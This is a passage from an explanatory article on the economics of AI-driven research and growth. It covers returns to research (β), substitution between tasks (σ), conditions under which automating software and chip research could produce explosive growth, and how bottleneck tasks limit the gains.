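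The stock-market evidence is less favourable. Asterisk reports that an earlier version of the study by Fort and colleagues found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen. The magazine interprets this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than they used to, but it could equally mean that the average patent contains less of value.

TFP has the opposite weakness, since it reflects much more than ideas. Asterisk gives the example of a seed company that keeps developing better varieties while farmers don't buy them because they are wary of the risk. Crop yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would show research productivity falling even though the research had gone well. Fort and colleagues add that a model in which β can differ by period and industry will fit almost any data.

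Most of this criticism does not apply to transistor density, because density is a physical property of the product and chip buyers adopted each generation quickly. But chips also have the smallest β. The economy-wide β of 3.1 depends much more on the assumption that TFP growth measures ideas, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that research on a given product has diminishing returns.

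### What the common drag could be

Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from each other's ideas. The Economic Innovation Group also points to slower growth of the labour force, which leads to fewer start-ups, and to lobbying by large firms to keep competitors out. Asterisk emphasises competition, citing a 2017 study by Ryan Decker and colleagues in which the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Some of the drag may also be an artefact of the data, which include only sales by firms' US establishments, even though many firms now design products at home and make them abroad.

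None of these studies identifies the cause. The common term can account for the slowdown since the 1990s, but it was about as high at the end of the period as in 1977–1982, so it cannot explain why growth did not rise over four decades in which research nearly tripled. It also includes every idea that firms did not patent. If unpatented ideas, such as better ways of running a warehouse, had become harder to find, the common term would have fallen just as Fort and colleagues observed. They raise this possibility themselves and cannot exclude it with their data.

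### A firm with a million AI researchers

Suppose a firm's million AI researchers are as good as human researchers and double the economy's total research effort. If β is 3.1, the growth rate of A doubles at first to 2.4 percent a year, but the effect fades over a few decades, leaving A 25 percent higher than it would have been. To keep A growing at 2.4 percent, research effort would have to grow 7.4 percent a year, doubling about every nine years.

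The choice of field would matter a great deal to the firm. Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.2 for chips. Physical limits aside, this implies that doubling all chip research would eventually make transistor density 32 times what it would otherwise have been, putting it ten years ahead of schedule. Doubling all corn research, where β is 4.5 or more, would eventually raise yields by at most 17 percent.

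If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers would produce plenty of patents, but not in proportion to their number. At an elasticity of 0.48, a firm that increased its researchers a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, would get about nine times as many patents. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover ordinary budget changes, and a million copies of one AI system might duplicate each other's work more than a million people would. The firm could still expect its own sales to grow faster, but the rest of the economy would benefit less because whatever has been slowing all firms would remain. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that millions of artificial geniuses might not automatically bring a productivity boom, and that policy should also promote competition and the movement of workers, capital and ideas between firms.

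The firm could work on both obstacles at once by assigning some of its AI to research and some to putting existing ideas into use. But if β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot permanently raise the growth rate. Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AI researchers could keep doubling every nine years for as long as firms can keep adding compute.

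## What happens to growth when AI replaces researchers

Compute costs money, so the number of AI researchers an economy can run depends on how much it produces. The number of human researchers does not rise with output in this way, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

For most of history, the population grew when output rose. More people found more ways to grow food, and more food kept more people alive. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). This feedback loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, higher output has led to more machines but not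 more people. If machines could do research, the loop would resume, because higher output would again add to the number of researchers.

### Machines in the ideas production function

The standard analysis dates from 2017. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the task model to research itself. Finding an idea takes many tasks, such as searching the literature, running experiments and analysing data. Capital performs a share f of them and people perform the rest. In the notation used here,

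new ideas per year = A^(1−β) × F(capital, researchers)

Suppose f rises once and then stays constant. If σ between research tasks is below 1, the tasks left to people eventually hold back the rest. A ends up higher than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change. If σ equals 1, the same rise in f permanently speeds up growth, because capital grows with the economy and now matters more in research. If σ is above 1, machines can fully substitute for researchers, and growth explodes even if automation stops. Aghion and colleagues see this last result as a reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

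When automation continues year after year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each task gets more of them. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks every year and σ is 0.5, the effect is equivalent to research effort growing 4 percent a year with no extra researchers. At β = 3.1, that sustains growth in A of 1.3 percent a year, slightly more than the US average since 1950. Gradual automation could therefore replace population growth as the source of rising living standards without causing explosive growth.

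Once machines perform every research task, capital takes the researchers' place in the equation:

new ideas per year = K × A^(1−β)

New ideas raise output, and part of the extra output becomes new capital. If K grows in step with A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1−β). For β below 1, growth therefore speeds up as ideas accumulate, and A reaches infinity after

1 / ((1−β) × starting growth rate) years.

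With β = 0.5, output becomes infinite in a century if growth starts at 2 percent a year, and in two years if it starts at 100 percent. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. In their Type I explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

For β above 1, growth slows even though no human is needed. If β for the whole economy is 3.1, fully automating research is therefore not enough for an explosion. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond. AI might be a better fisherman, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". They add that part of the difficulty may lie with the researchers, because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape this burden. The β that economists measured for human researchers could then be too high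 for AI, though nobody knows by how much.

An explosion does not always require full automation either. Let output be A·K^α·L^(1−α), where α is capital's share of income and 1−α is the labour share. With σ = 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes if

f / ((1−α)·β) > 1

In their example, machines perform half the research tasks, and α and β are both 0.5. The left side is then 2, well above the threshold. With β at 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, however, it reaches only 0.54 even when f is 100 percent. (Jones has since marked one step of the published proof as wrong. The economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro a short one, so the result stands.)

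### Why self-improving software need not explode

An economy-wide β hides large differences between fields, and the fields AI depends on have some of the lowest values. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, May 2026) models several kinds of research that feed into one another, each with its own β. The main kinds are software research, chip research and research in the rest of the economy.

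Take software first, and hold the number and quality of chips fixed. Let S be the amount of cognitive work that AI gets out of a given chip. If AI does all the software research, doubling S doubles the number of researchers. Putting S in the place of researchers in Jones's equation gives

growth rate of S = δ × S^(1−β)

At β = 1 the exponent is zero. Each doubling of S doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling also takes twice as much research, so S keeps growing at a constant rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. At β = 0.8, each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and S reaches infinity in less than eight years. At β = 1.25, each later doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, and the tenth takes nearly five years.

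In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this conclusion does not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

### How the loops reinforce each other

Software does not improve in isolation. The amount of cognitive work that AI can do, called effective compute here, is the product of three things:

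effective compute = software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × spending on chips

Doubling all three gives eight times as much AI labour. Better chips therefore increase the AI labour available for software research, and better software does the same for chip research. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output, which pays for more research.

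One can see how strong these loops are by tracing a 1 percent increase in effective compute through the economy. In the base model σ equals 1, so 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort in a field by f percent, where f is the share of that field's tasks that AI performs. Technology in the field eventually rises by f/β percent, as with the doubling of researchers in Jones's model. The subscripts S, H and A stand for software, hardware (chips) and all other technology, and fY is the share of workers' tasks in ordinary production that AI performs.

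| Where the extra AI labour works | How it leads to more effective compute | Eventual increase |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | Each chip does more | fS/βS percent |
| Chip research | Each dollar buys more computing | fH/βH percent |
| Other research | Higher output pays for more chips | fA/((1−α)βA) percent |
| Ordinary production | Higher output pays for more chips | fY percent |

The factor 1−α appears because higher income also pays for more machines, so in the long run output rises by 1/(1−α) times the direct gain. In ordinary production the factor cancels out, because workers' tasks account for only the labour share of income and replacing them directly adds just (1−α)·fY percent.

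Growth explodes if the 1 percent comes back as more than 1 percent:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

If the sum is 0.5, the original 1 percent brings another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total gain of 2 percent. The loops then double the effect of any outside improvement without causing an explosion. If the sum is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

The third term on the left comes from chip research. The fourth is the condition that Aghion and colleagues had already found for an economy with one kind of research, so their result is a special case.

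### How little automation it takes

The values to insert are βS = 1 for software, βH = 0.2 for chips, βA = 3.1 for everything else, and a labour share of 0.6. If AI performs the same share f of tasks everywhere, the sum is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 7.5f. It passes 1 when f passes 13 percent. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

| Where AI performs a share f of the tasks | Sum | Share needed for an explosion |
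|---|---|---|
| All research and production | 7.5f | 13% |
| Software and chip research only | 6f | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | even 100% gives only steady growth |
| Other research only | 0.54f | impossible |

Davidson and colleagues obtain thresholds of 13, 17 and 20 percent. These are surprisingly low because βH is so small that chip research supplies five of the 7.5 points in the first row. The software and chip loops can also produce an explosion together when neither would alone. If AI did half of all software research and 12 percent of chip research, the sum would be 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1.

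In one simulation, AI performs all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. So little automation in the other sectors is enough because full automation of software research already contributes exactly 1, the threshold for a singularity, and the 5 percent elsewhere adds 0.33.

The speed also arises because Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, which is much faster than economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds every year, so this measure of software efficiency doubles in under eight months. The equations reach infinity much sooner when growth starts at such a pace than when it starts at 2 percent.

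The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated and doesn't forecast when that will happen. The condition also leaves out permits, electricity shortages and the years it takes to build a chip factory. Its strongest assumptions are about β and σ.

### How firmly anyone knows β for software

The value of 1 for software lies in the middle of a wide spread. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill collect estimates by the research group Epoch AI of how many times efficiency doubles when the total research put into a field doubles. The inverse of each figure is roughly β:

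| Software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | 0.3 |

These figures count only doing the same job with less computing. Research also gives AI new abilities, which is a reason to use a lower β, while the limited supply of computing for experiments is a reason to use a higher one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate, adjusted for both, of 1.2 doublings (range 0.4 to 3.6), which is equivalent to a β of 0.8 (range 0.3 to 2.5).

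Recent data from AI companies do not narrow the range for β. If technology and research effort both grow steadily, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of technology. Cunningham and colleagues report that the stock of AI chips, which can serve as a proxy for research effort, grows about 3.3-fold a year. They cite estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. The slow estimate implies a β of 2.9 and the fast one implies 0.5, while the common estimate of threefold a year implies about 1.1. Outsiders cannot estimate β much more precisely because companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

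The six-year result holds for only part of this range of β. With the other values unchanged, the sum in the simulation stays above 1 as long as βS is below about 1.5. If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, βS would have to be below about 1.15, and the chess figure would be too high.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate progress at about 50 percent. They raise this to about 75 percent for software and chip research together, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. These are their own judgements, from what they call a rough note, but the 50 percent estimate is a fair summary of the software data.

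### Why β may not stay fixed

The condition treats each β as a constant, but an explosion would carry technology far outside the range in which anyone has measured β. The estimate for chips covers an unusually long range, since transistor density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Another rise of that size on a flat chip would require transistors smaller than atoms. Chip designers can stack layers or change materials, but there is no reason to expect β to stay the same throughout such a rise.

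Software can also be improved only so far. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, further improvements can at most double its speed. AI may also speed up some parts of model-building but not others, and the parts it cannot speed up would then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI becomes useful for the part that holds it back.

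Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill agree that acceleration would be one part of an S-curve that eventually flattens. Output cannot become infinite, so a model that predicts infinite output by a certain date must stop being accurate by then. Acceleration that ended after a thousandfold gain in AI labour would still transform research.

The base model's assumption that σ = 1 also removes a limit that may be real. If AI performs 20 percent of the tasks in a field, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort fourfold (1,000^0.2), and a further thousandfold increase raises it fourfold again. Research effort can keep growing this way without limit, however few people work on the remaining 80 percent. If σ were below 1, those remaining tasks would limit research effort unless automation kept spreading to new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their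 result if automation spreads fast enough.

### Researchers in parallel, and loops that take time

A thousand researchers working at once do not necessarily find a thousand times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ of 1 or less, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains:

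new ideas per year = δ × researchers^λ × A^(1−β)

Software that improves itself then accelerates only if β is below λ, rather than below 1. This condition is less demanding than it seems because past data already reflect duplication. Long-run growth rates of research effort and technology can be used to estimate only the ratio β/λ, and the condition for an explosion depends on the same ratio. A low λ mainly slows the start. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers overnight raises the growth rate by 41 percent, compared with 100 percent at λ = 1. λ may also be lower for copies of one AI system than for human researchers.

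Ord makes the more basic objection that the equations let every improvement speed up research immediately. In reality, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. To reach infinity by a fixed date, this loop would have to run infinitely many times, so the time for each round would have to shrink towards zero.

He illustrates this with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Using the faster computers, they double the speed again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. If no doubling could take less than three months, fewer than 16 would fit into those four years, and speed would remain finite.

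Growth can still be faster than exponential even if every round takes the same time, because each round may bring a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger against infinite output than against very fast growth. It also suggests the loops would run at very different speeds. A company can train a new model in months, but a new generation of chips needs new factories, and the loop through national output is slower still.

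### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop directly, without assuming that AI performs all of the research. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate, even with no growth in staff or computing, if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived and is rising, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

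The loop is at about 0.6 of the strength it needs. If we used 0.6 as the software term in the condition, 5 percent automation in the other sectors would bring the sum to about 0.93, just short of an explosion. The comparison is loose, because the 0.6 rests on engineers' own estimates and on the same uncertain returns to research as before. But it suggests that the economy could reach the threshold without fully automating software research. Even at 0.6, the loop multiplies the eventual gain from any outside improvement by two and a half.

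An acceleration in software might also have little effect on most of the economy. AI companies can check quickly whether a change to an algorithm saves computing, so AI may become very good at finding such changes without becoming equally good at work whose results are harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that raise output. If only narrow capabilities improved, S would rise rapidly while the economic feedback loop stayed weak.

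### Where in the research process AI helps

Davidson and colleagues describe AI's role in each field with a single number, the share of tasks it performs. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue that the results depend on which tasks AI performs. They treat AI as a tool for searching huge numbers of possible combinations, while people still supply the judgement.

*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026), a talk on joint work, divides research into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, producing a design and testing it. AI performs best in the design stage, where there are too many possibilities to try one by one, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data. In drug discovery, it can screen billions of candidate molecules, but the winning molecule still has to go through clinical trials that take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per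 drug. In chip design, AI has cut circuit layout from months to hours, but people still choose what the chip is for and a factory still has to make and test it. In software, nearly every stage takes place on a computer, so AI can go through the whole cycle thousands of times.

Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of research as a whole. Taken literally, this implies larger gains from AI than his examples do, because a tenfold gain in design would make research ten times as productive no matter how long the trials last. Drug development looks more like a case where the times of the stages add up. If designing a molecule takes five years and testing it takes ten, even instant design would save only a third of the time.

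People's skill in using AI may be another constraint. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, better AI raises scientific productivity more when a larger share of scientists are experts in using it. As preliminary evidence, Oettl showed that after the language model BERT came out in 2018, the share of AI experts grew more in the branches of social science and the humanities that already had more of them. This doesn't show whether those branches made more discoveries.

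AI could change β as it spreads. Oettl cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain part of the difference in the number of papers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models how the narrowing of topics could affect growth. In the model, researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas, and they choose ideas that are closer together as AI takes over more tasks. Automation speeds up the growth of knowledge at first, but beyond a certain level further automation slows it. The condition for an explosion doesn't account for this effect, because it assumes that β stays the same as f rises.

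Agrawal and colleagues assume, without basing this on evidence about future systems, that human judgement is indispensable for work such as forming a hypothesis from sparse data. Transformative AI, as defined earlier, might well supply that judgement too, but it could not replace clinical trials or chip factories in the same way. This limit matters most for chips, because the low automation thresholds depend mainly on chip research, and a new chip has to be manufactured before it can run more AI researchers.

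## How tasks that AI cannot do limit the gain

Clinical trials and chip factories are weak links, the essential tasks that hold back total output when σ is below 1. The idea comes partly from the "O-ring" model of economic development that Kremer published in 1993. As the Conversable Economist recounts, the space shuttle Challenger helped inspire the model when it exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold. In growth models, a weak link usually improves more slowly than other tasks rather than failing outright.

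Weak links also make an economy fragile. In the engineering office described earlier, with σ at 0.5, doing ten times as much calculation raised output by about 80 percent. Losing nine-tenths of the calculation would cut output to less than a fifth of its original level. Charles Jones concludes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its risks arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one link.

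### What infinite software would add

Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at a fixed group of tasks. With many tasks, the formula for the engineering office becomes

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum over all tasks of αᵢ·Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

Xᵢ is the quantity of task i and αᵢ its weight. In a competitive market, each task's share of income equals its share of this sum. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as its quantity goes to infinity. Suppose this happens to tasks that earn a share s of income, while the quantity of every other task stays put. The sum falls to 1−s times its old value, and solving for Y gives

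new output / old output = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1−s). Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Other combinations give these multiples of current output:

| Share of income earned by the tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
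| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what labour earns. At their σ of 0.3, AI that did all of this work infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth. According to the Conversable Economist, GDP rises by a similar 19 percent in Charles Jones's 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for 50 percent of inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

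These estimates of the gains are probably too low, for two reasons. The 2 percent figure for software is roughly the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers at banks and carmakers. The calculation also holds the set of tasks fixed, but free software would spread to tasks that people now do without it.

The second reason matters more. If the inputs to the other tasks stay fixed, the office workers whose jobs AI takes over do nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks instead, and were as productive there as the people already doing them, each remaining task would get 1/(1−s) times its former inputs. This would multiply output by the same factor, on top of the original gain. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the total gain would be 78 percent instead of 19. Few accountants would be as productive as working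 electricians, so 78 percent is an upper limit for this case, but even partial retraining would add a lot.

### A laboratory with a fixed budget

A company laboratory can move resources more easily than a whole economy can, because it can spend what it saves on one task on another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that has a fixed budget and spreads it over research tasks to make progress as fast as possible. (He is an economist at Northwestern University and, like Charles Jones, one of the co-authors of Aghion and colleagues.)

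How much AI helps such a laboratory depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Benjamin Jones measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which converts to the notation used here as σ = 1/(1−θ). His main case of θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5, and his milder case of θ = −½ to σ = 0.67.

Take a laboratory in which people do everything, and let AI take over a share f of the tasks at 1/c of the cost of a person. His Proposition 1 then implies

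speed-up = [f·c^(−(1−σ)) + (1−f)]^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, this gives the following multiples of the original rate of progress:

| Cost advantage of AI (c) | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 90% of tasks | AI does all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 28 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 61 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | unlimited |

With unlimited AI on half the tasks, progress is four times as fast. The formula for infinite software accounts for only a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from the half of the laboratory's budget that used to go to the tasks AI now does for free, which the laboratory can spend on doubling its effort on the remaining tasks. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, each effect contributes a factor of ten, so progress is 100 times as fast.

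This holds only if spending more money gets more of the remaining tasks done. A laboratory can hire more technicians, but it cannot make side effects appear sooner in patients. Where the remaining task is mostly waiting, the lower factors of two and ten are more accurate.

The table also shows why Benjamin Jones cares more about the range of tasks AI can do than about its raw intelligence. When AI does half the tasks, cutting its cost from a hundredth of a person's to zero speeds up progress only a little. Keeping the cost at a hundredth and extending AI from half the tasks to 90 percent of them makes progress more than eight times as fast.

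Because laboratories already use machines, most of Benjamin Jones's examples start with people receiving two thirds of research spending and doing half the tasks. If every existing machine became infinitely productive and people kept all their tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. These machines include telescopes, centrifuges and electricity, which intelligence alone doesn't improve. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. If infinitely productive machines did all the non-labour tasks and 90 percent of the researchers' tasks, it would be 225 times as fast.

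He counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is at the low end of estimates of how much the Industrial Revolution sped up growth. At σ = 0.5, machines cannot achieve this, however intelligent they are, until they do about half of what researchers now do. If they do 60 percent of it, they have to become about 100 times as productive to reach the tenfold speedup, and at 80 percent, about ten times as productive is enough. A datacenter full of geniuses that could do only 40 percent of researchers' tasks would speed up progress about sixfold at most.

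These multiples describe the rate of progress just after the change, and they fade if β is above zero. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, a hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually raise A by a factor of 4.4, and a fourfold increase would raise it by 56 percent.

Benjamin Jones adds that weak links may limit growth twice, first within each field of research and then between the industries that use the results. If one of two equally important industries becomes ten times as productive, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 0.5, total output rises about 1.8-fold when workers stay in their industries and 2.3-fold when they can move. For the whole economy to accelerate tenfold, AI would therefore have to overcome the bottlenecks in most fields.

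He still thinks smaller accelerations matter. Over 150 years, productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year multiplies living standards about 15-fold, and growth of 2.6 percent multiplies them nearly 50-fold.

### How strong the bottlenecks in research are

The results depend heavily on σ. Unlimited AI on 90 percent of the laboratory's tasks would speed up progress 100-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 27-fold if σ is 0.3.

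The best direct evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared how research teams with different members performed in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. σ was apparently below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. But the study measured how well one team member makes up for another, and σ may be different between a machine that does the statistics and the person who chooses the question.

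Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the speed of a whole system is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, which is exactly the formula for σ = 0.5. The formula applies whenever steps follow one another and their times add up.

Other evidence is historical. Benjamin Jones estimates that he would need a lifetime to invert the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand. His computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. He also cites a comment on his paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who notes that computing transformed some key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work, and new instruments can create new tasks for them.

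The regression example is evidence against a σ well above 1, but it can't distinguish σ = 1 from σ = 0.5. Suppose matrix inversion is 5 percent of an economist's work and becomes a billion times as productive. Progress in economics would be only 2.8 times as fast at σ = 1, and its speed would barely change at σ = 0.5. Nobody measures that progress well enough to tell which has happened.

Tests of AI systems could provide better evidence. In PaperBench, a test from 2025, AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and the work is divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time managed 21 percent. If it did those tasks for free and people did the rest, replication would be at most 1.6 times as fast at σ = 0.5. If it did 80 percent of the tasks, replication would be at most 25 times as fast. Most tests report an average score, which lets a high mark on one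 task make up for a low mark on another. Benjamin Jones argues that this suits an exam but not the design of a rocket, where one mistake can ruin the whole design. He suggests experimentally varying the inputs to such tests to measure σ for the kind of work AI does.

### What past automation contributed

To estimate how weak links have affected the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti first split US productivity growth since 1950 into a part that comes from machines improving faster than people and a part that comes from everything else. Their full draft of March 2026 revised many numbers from January.

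Their accounting begins with a surprising result. A firm that replaces people with machines gradually will switch each task when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly does not. TFP growth is therefore

TFP growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital share × machines' lead

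The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti derive it in three steps:

1. Productivity per worker, after an adjustment for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.
2. Part of that growth arose because the same workers could concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which at σ = 0.3 is worth 1.7/(1−σ), or 2.4 percent. That leaves −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and for all other sources.
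3. TFP nevertheless grew 1.2 percent a year. Machines did 35 percent of the work by income share, so their lead must have been about (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or 3.6 percentage points before rounding.

The finding that people have hardly improved is less surprising given that the figures exclude the effects of education. Jones and Tonetti also think a college graduate today would probably not be much better at writing essays without a computer than one in 1950.

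They then calculated what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace, but firms can use them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The old machine tasks become so abundant that further improvement in them stops mattering, and capital's share of income falls to almost nothing instead of rising to 42 percent. If automation had stopped in 1987, later productivity growth would have been 57 percent lower for carmakers and 50 percent lower for retailers.

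The 87 percent is one of several possible answers to how much growth came from automation. By one definition the answer is zero, since the switch from person to machine adds nothing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February at a Princeton seminar series, puts it at around half. The scenario also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines just as fast with no new tasks to use them on, which Jones and Tonetti concede is doubtful.

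Step 2 is the weakest part. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results.

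In the paper's own checks, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation cuts the minimum lead of machines over people from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure in that case for the growth lost by stopping automation. Changing σ matters less. At σ = 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would still have removed at least 57 percent of TFP growth, and at σ = 0.5 it would have removed more than all of it. The claim that automation drove most past growth is plausible, but the 87 percent estimate deserves little confidence until somebody measures automation in another way.

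### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, research determines how fast machines improve. A fixed share of output funds research, new ideas improve machines much more than people, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Higher output then funds more ideas, as in the feedback loops of Davidson and colleagues. But the model sets σ at 0.3 and uses a single β of 3 for all research.

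The simulations use two speeds of machine improvement. In the slow case, machines everywhere keep the 3.6-point lead they have had since 1950. In the fast case, the lead is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not for at least a century, if ever | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

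In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. That figure was 19 percent in the January draft. In slides he showed in May 2026, Charles Jones put the figure at 15 percent and raised growth in the fast case to 13 percent by 2040.

The fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate, so its calendar dates already don't match the data. The length of the delay is more useful than the dates. Even when machines in every industry improve like computers, about 40 years pass before they take over the last essential tasks and growth explodes.

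Growth in the very long run depends on whether any task remains that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks might include calming a dementia patient through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve, whereas growth explodes if machines can do everything. In the slow case, the two futures look the same for about 75 years, so growth statistics could not be used to tell early on which one is coming.

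Jones and Tonetti also calculate the strength of the feedback loop, which plays the same role as the sum in the explosion condition and has the same threshold of 1. It is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one. A strength of 0.95 is slightly too low for an explosion, but with the population growing 1 percent a year, growth would still reach 19 percent a year in the distant future. The strength is inversely proportional to β, so a β of 2.8 instead of 3 would turn the slow case into an explosion. No estimate of β for the whole economy is precise enough to distinguish between those values. The finding that growth speeds up slowly over the next few decades is therefore much firmer than any conclusion about whether it eventually explodes.

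### How fast automation would have to spread

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic of weak links but object to what the simulations leave out. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that a growth economist would have recognised every part of the model ten years ago. The model has one stock of ideas, which improves all machines in fixed proportions, so unlike the model of Davidson and colleagues, it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves tractors.

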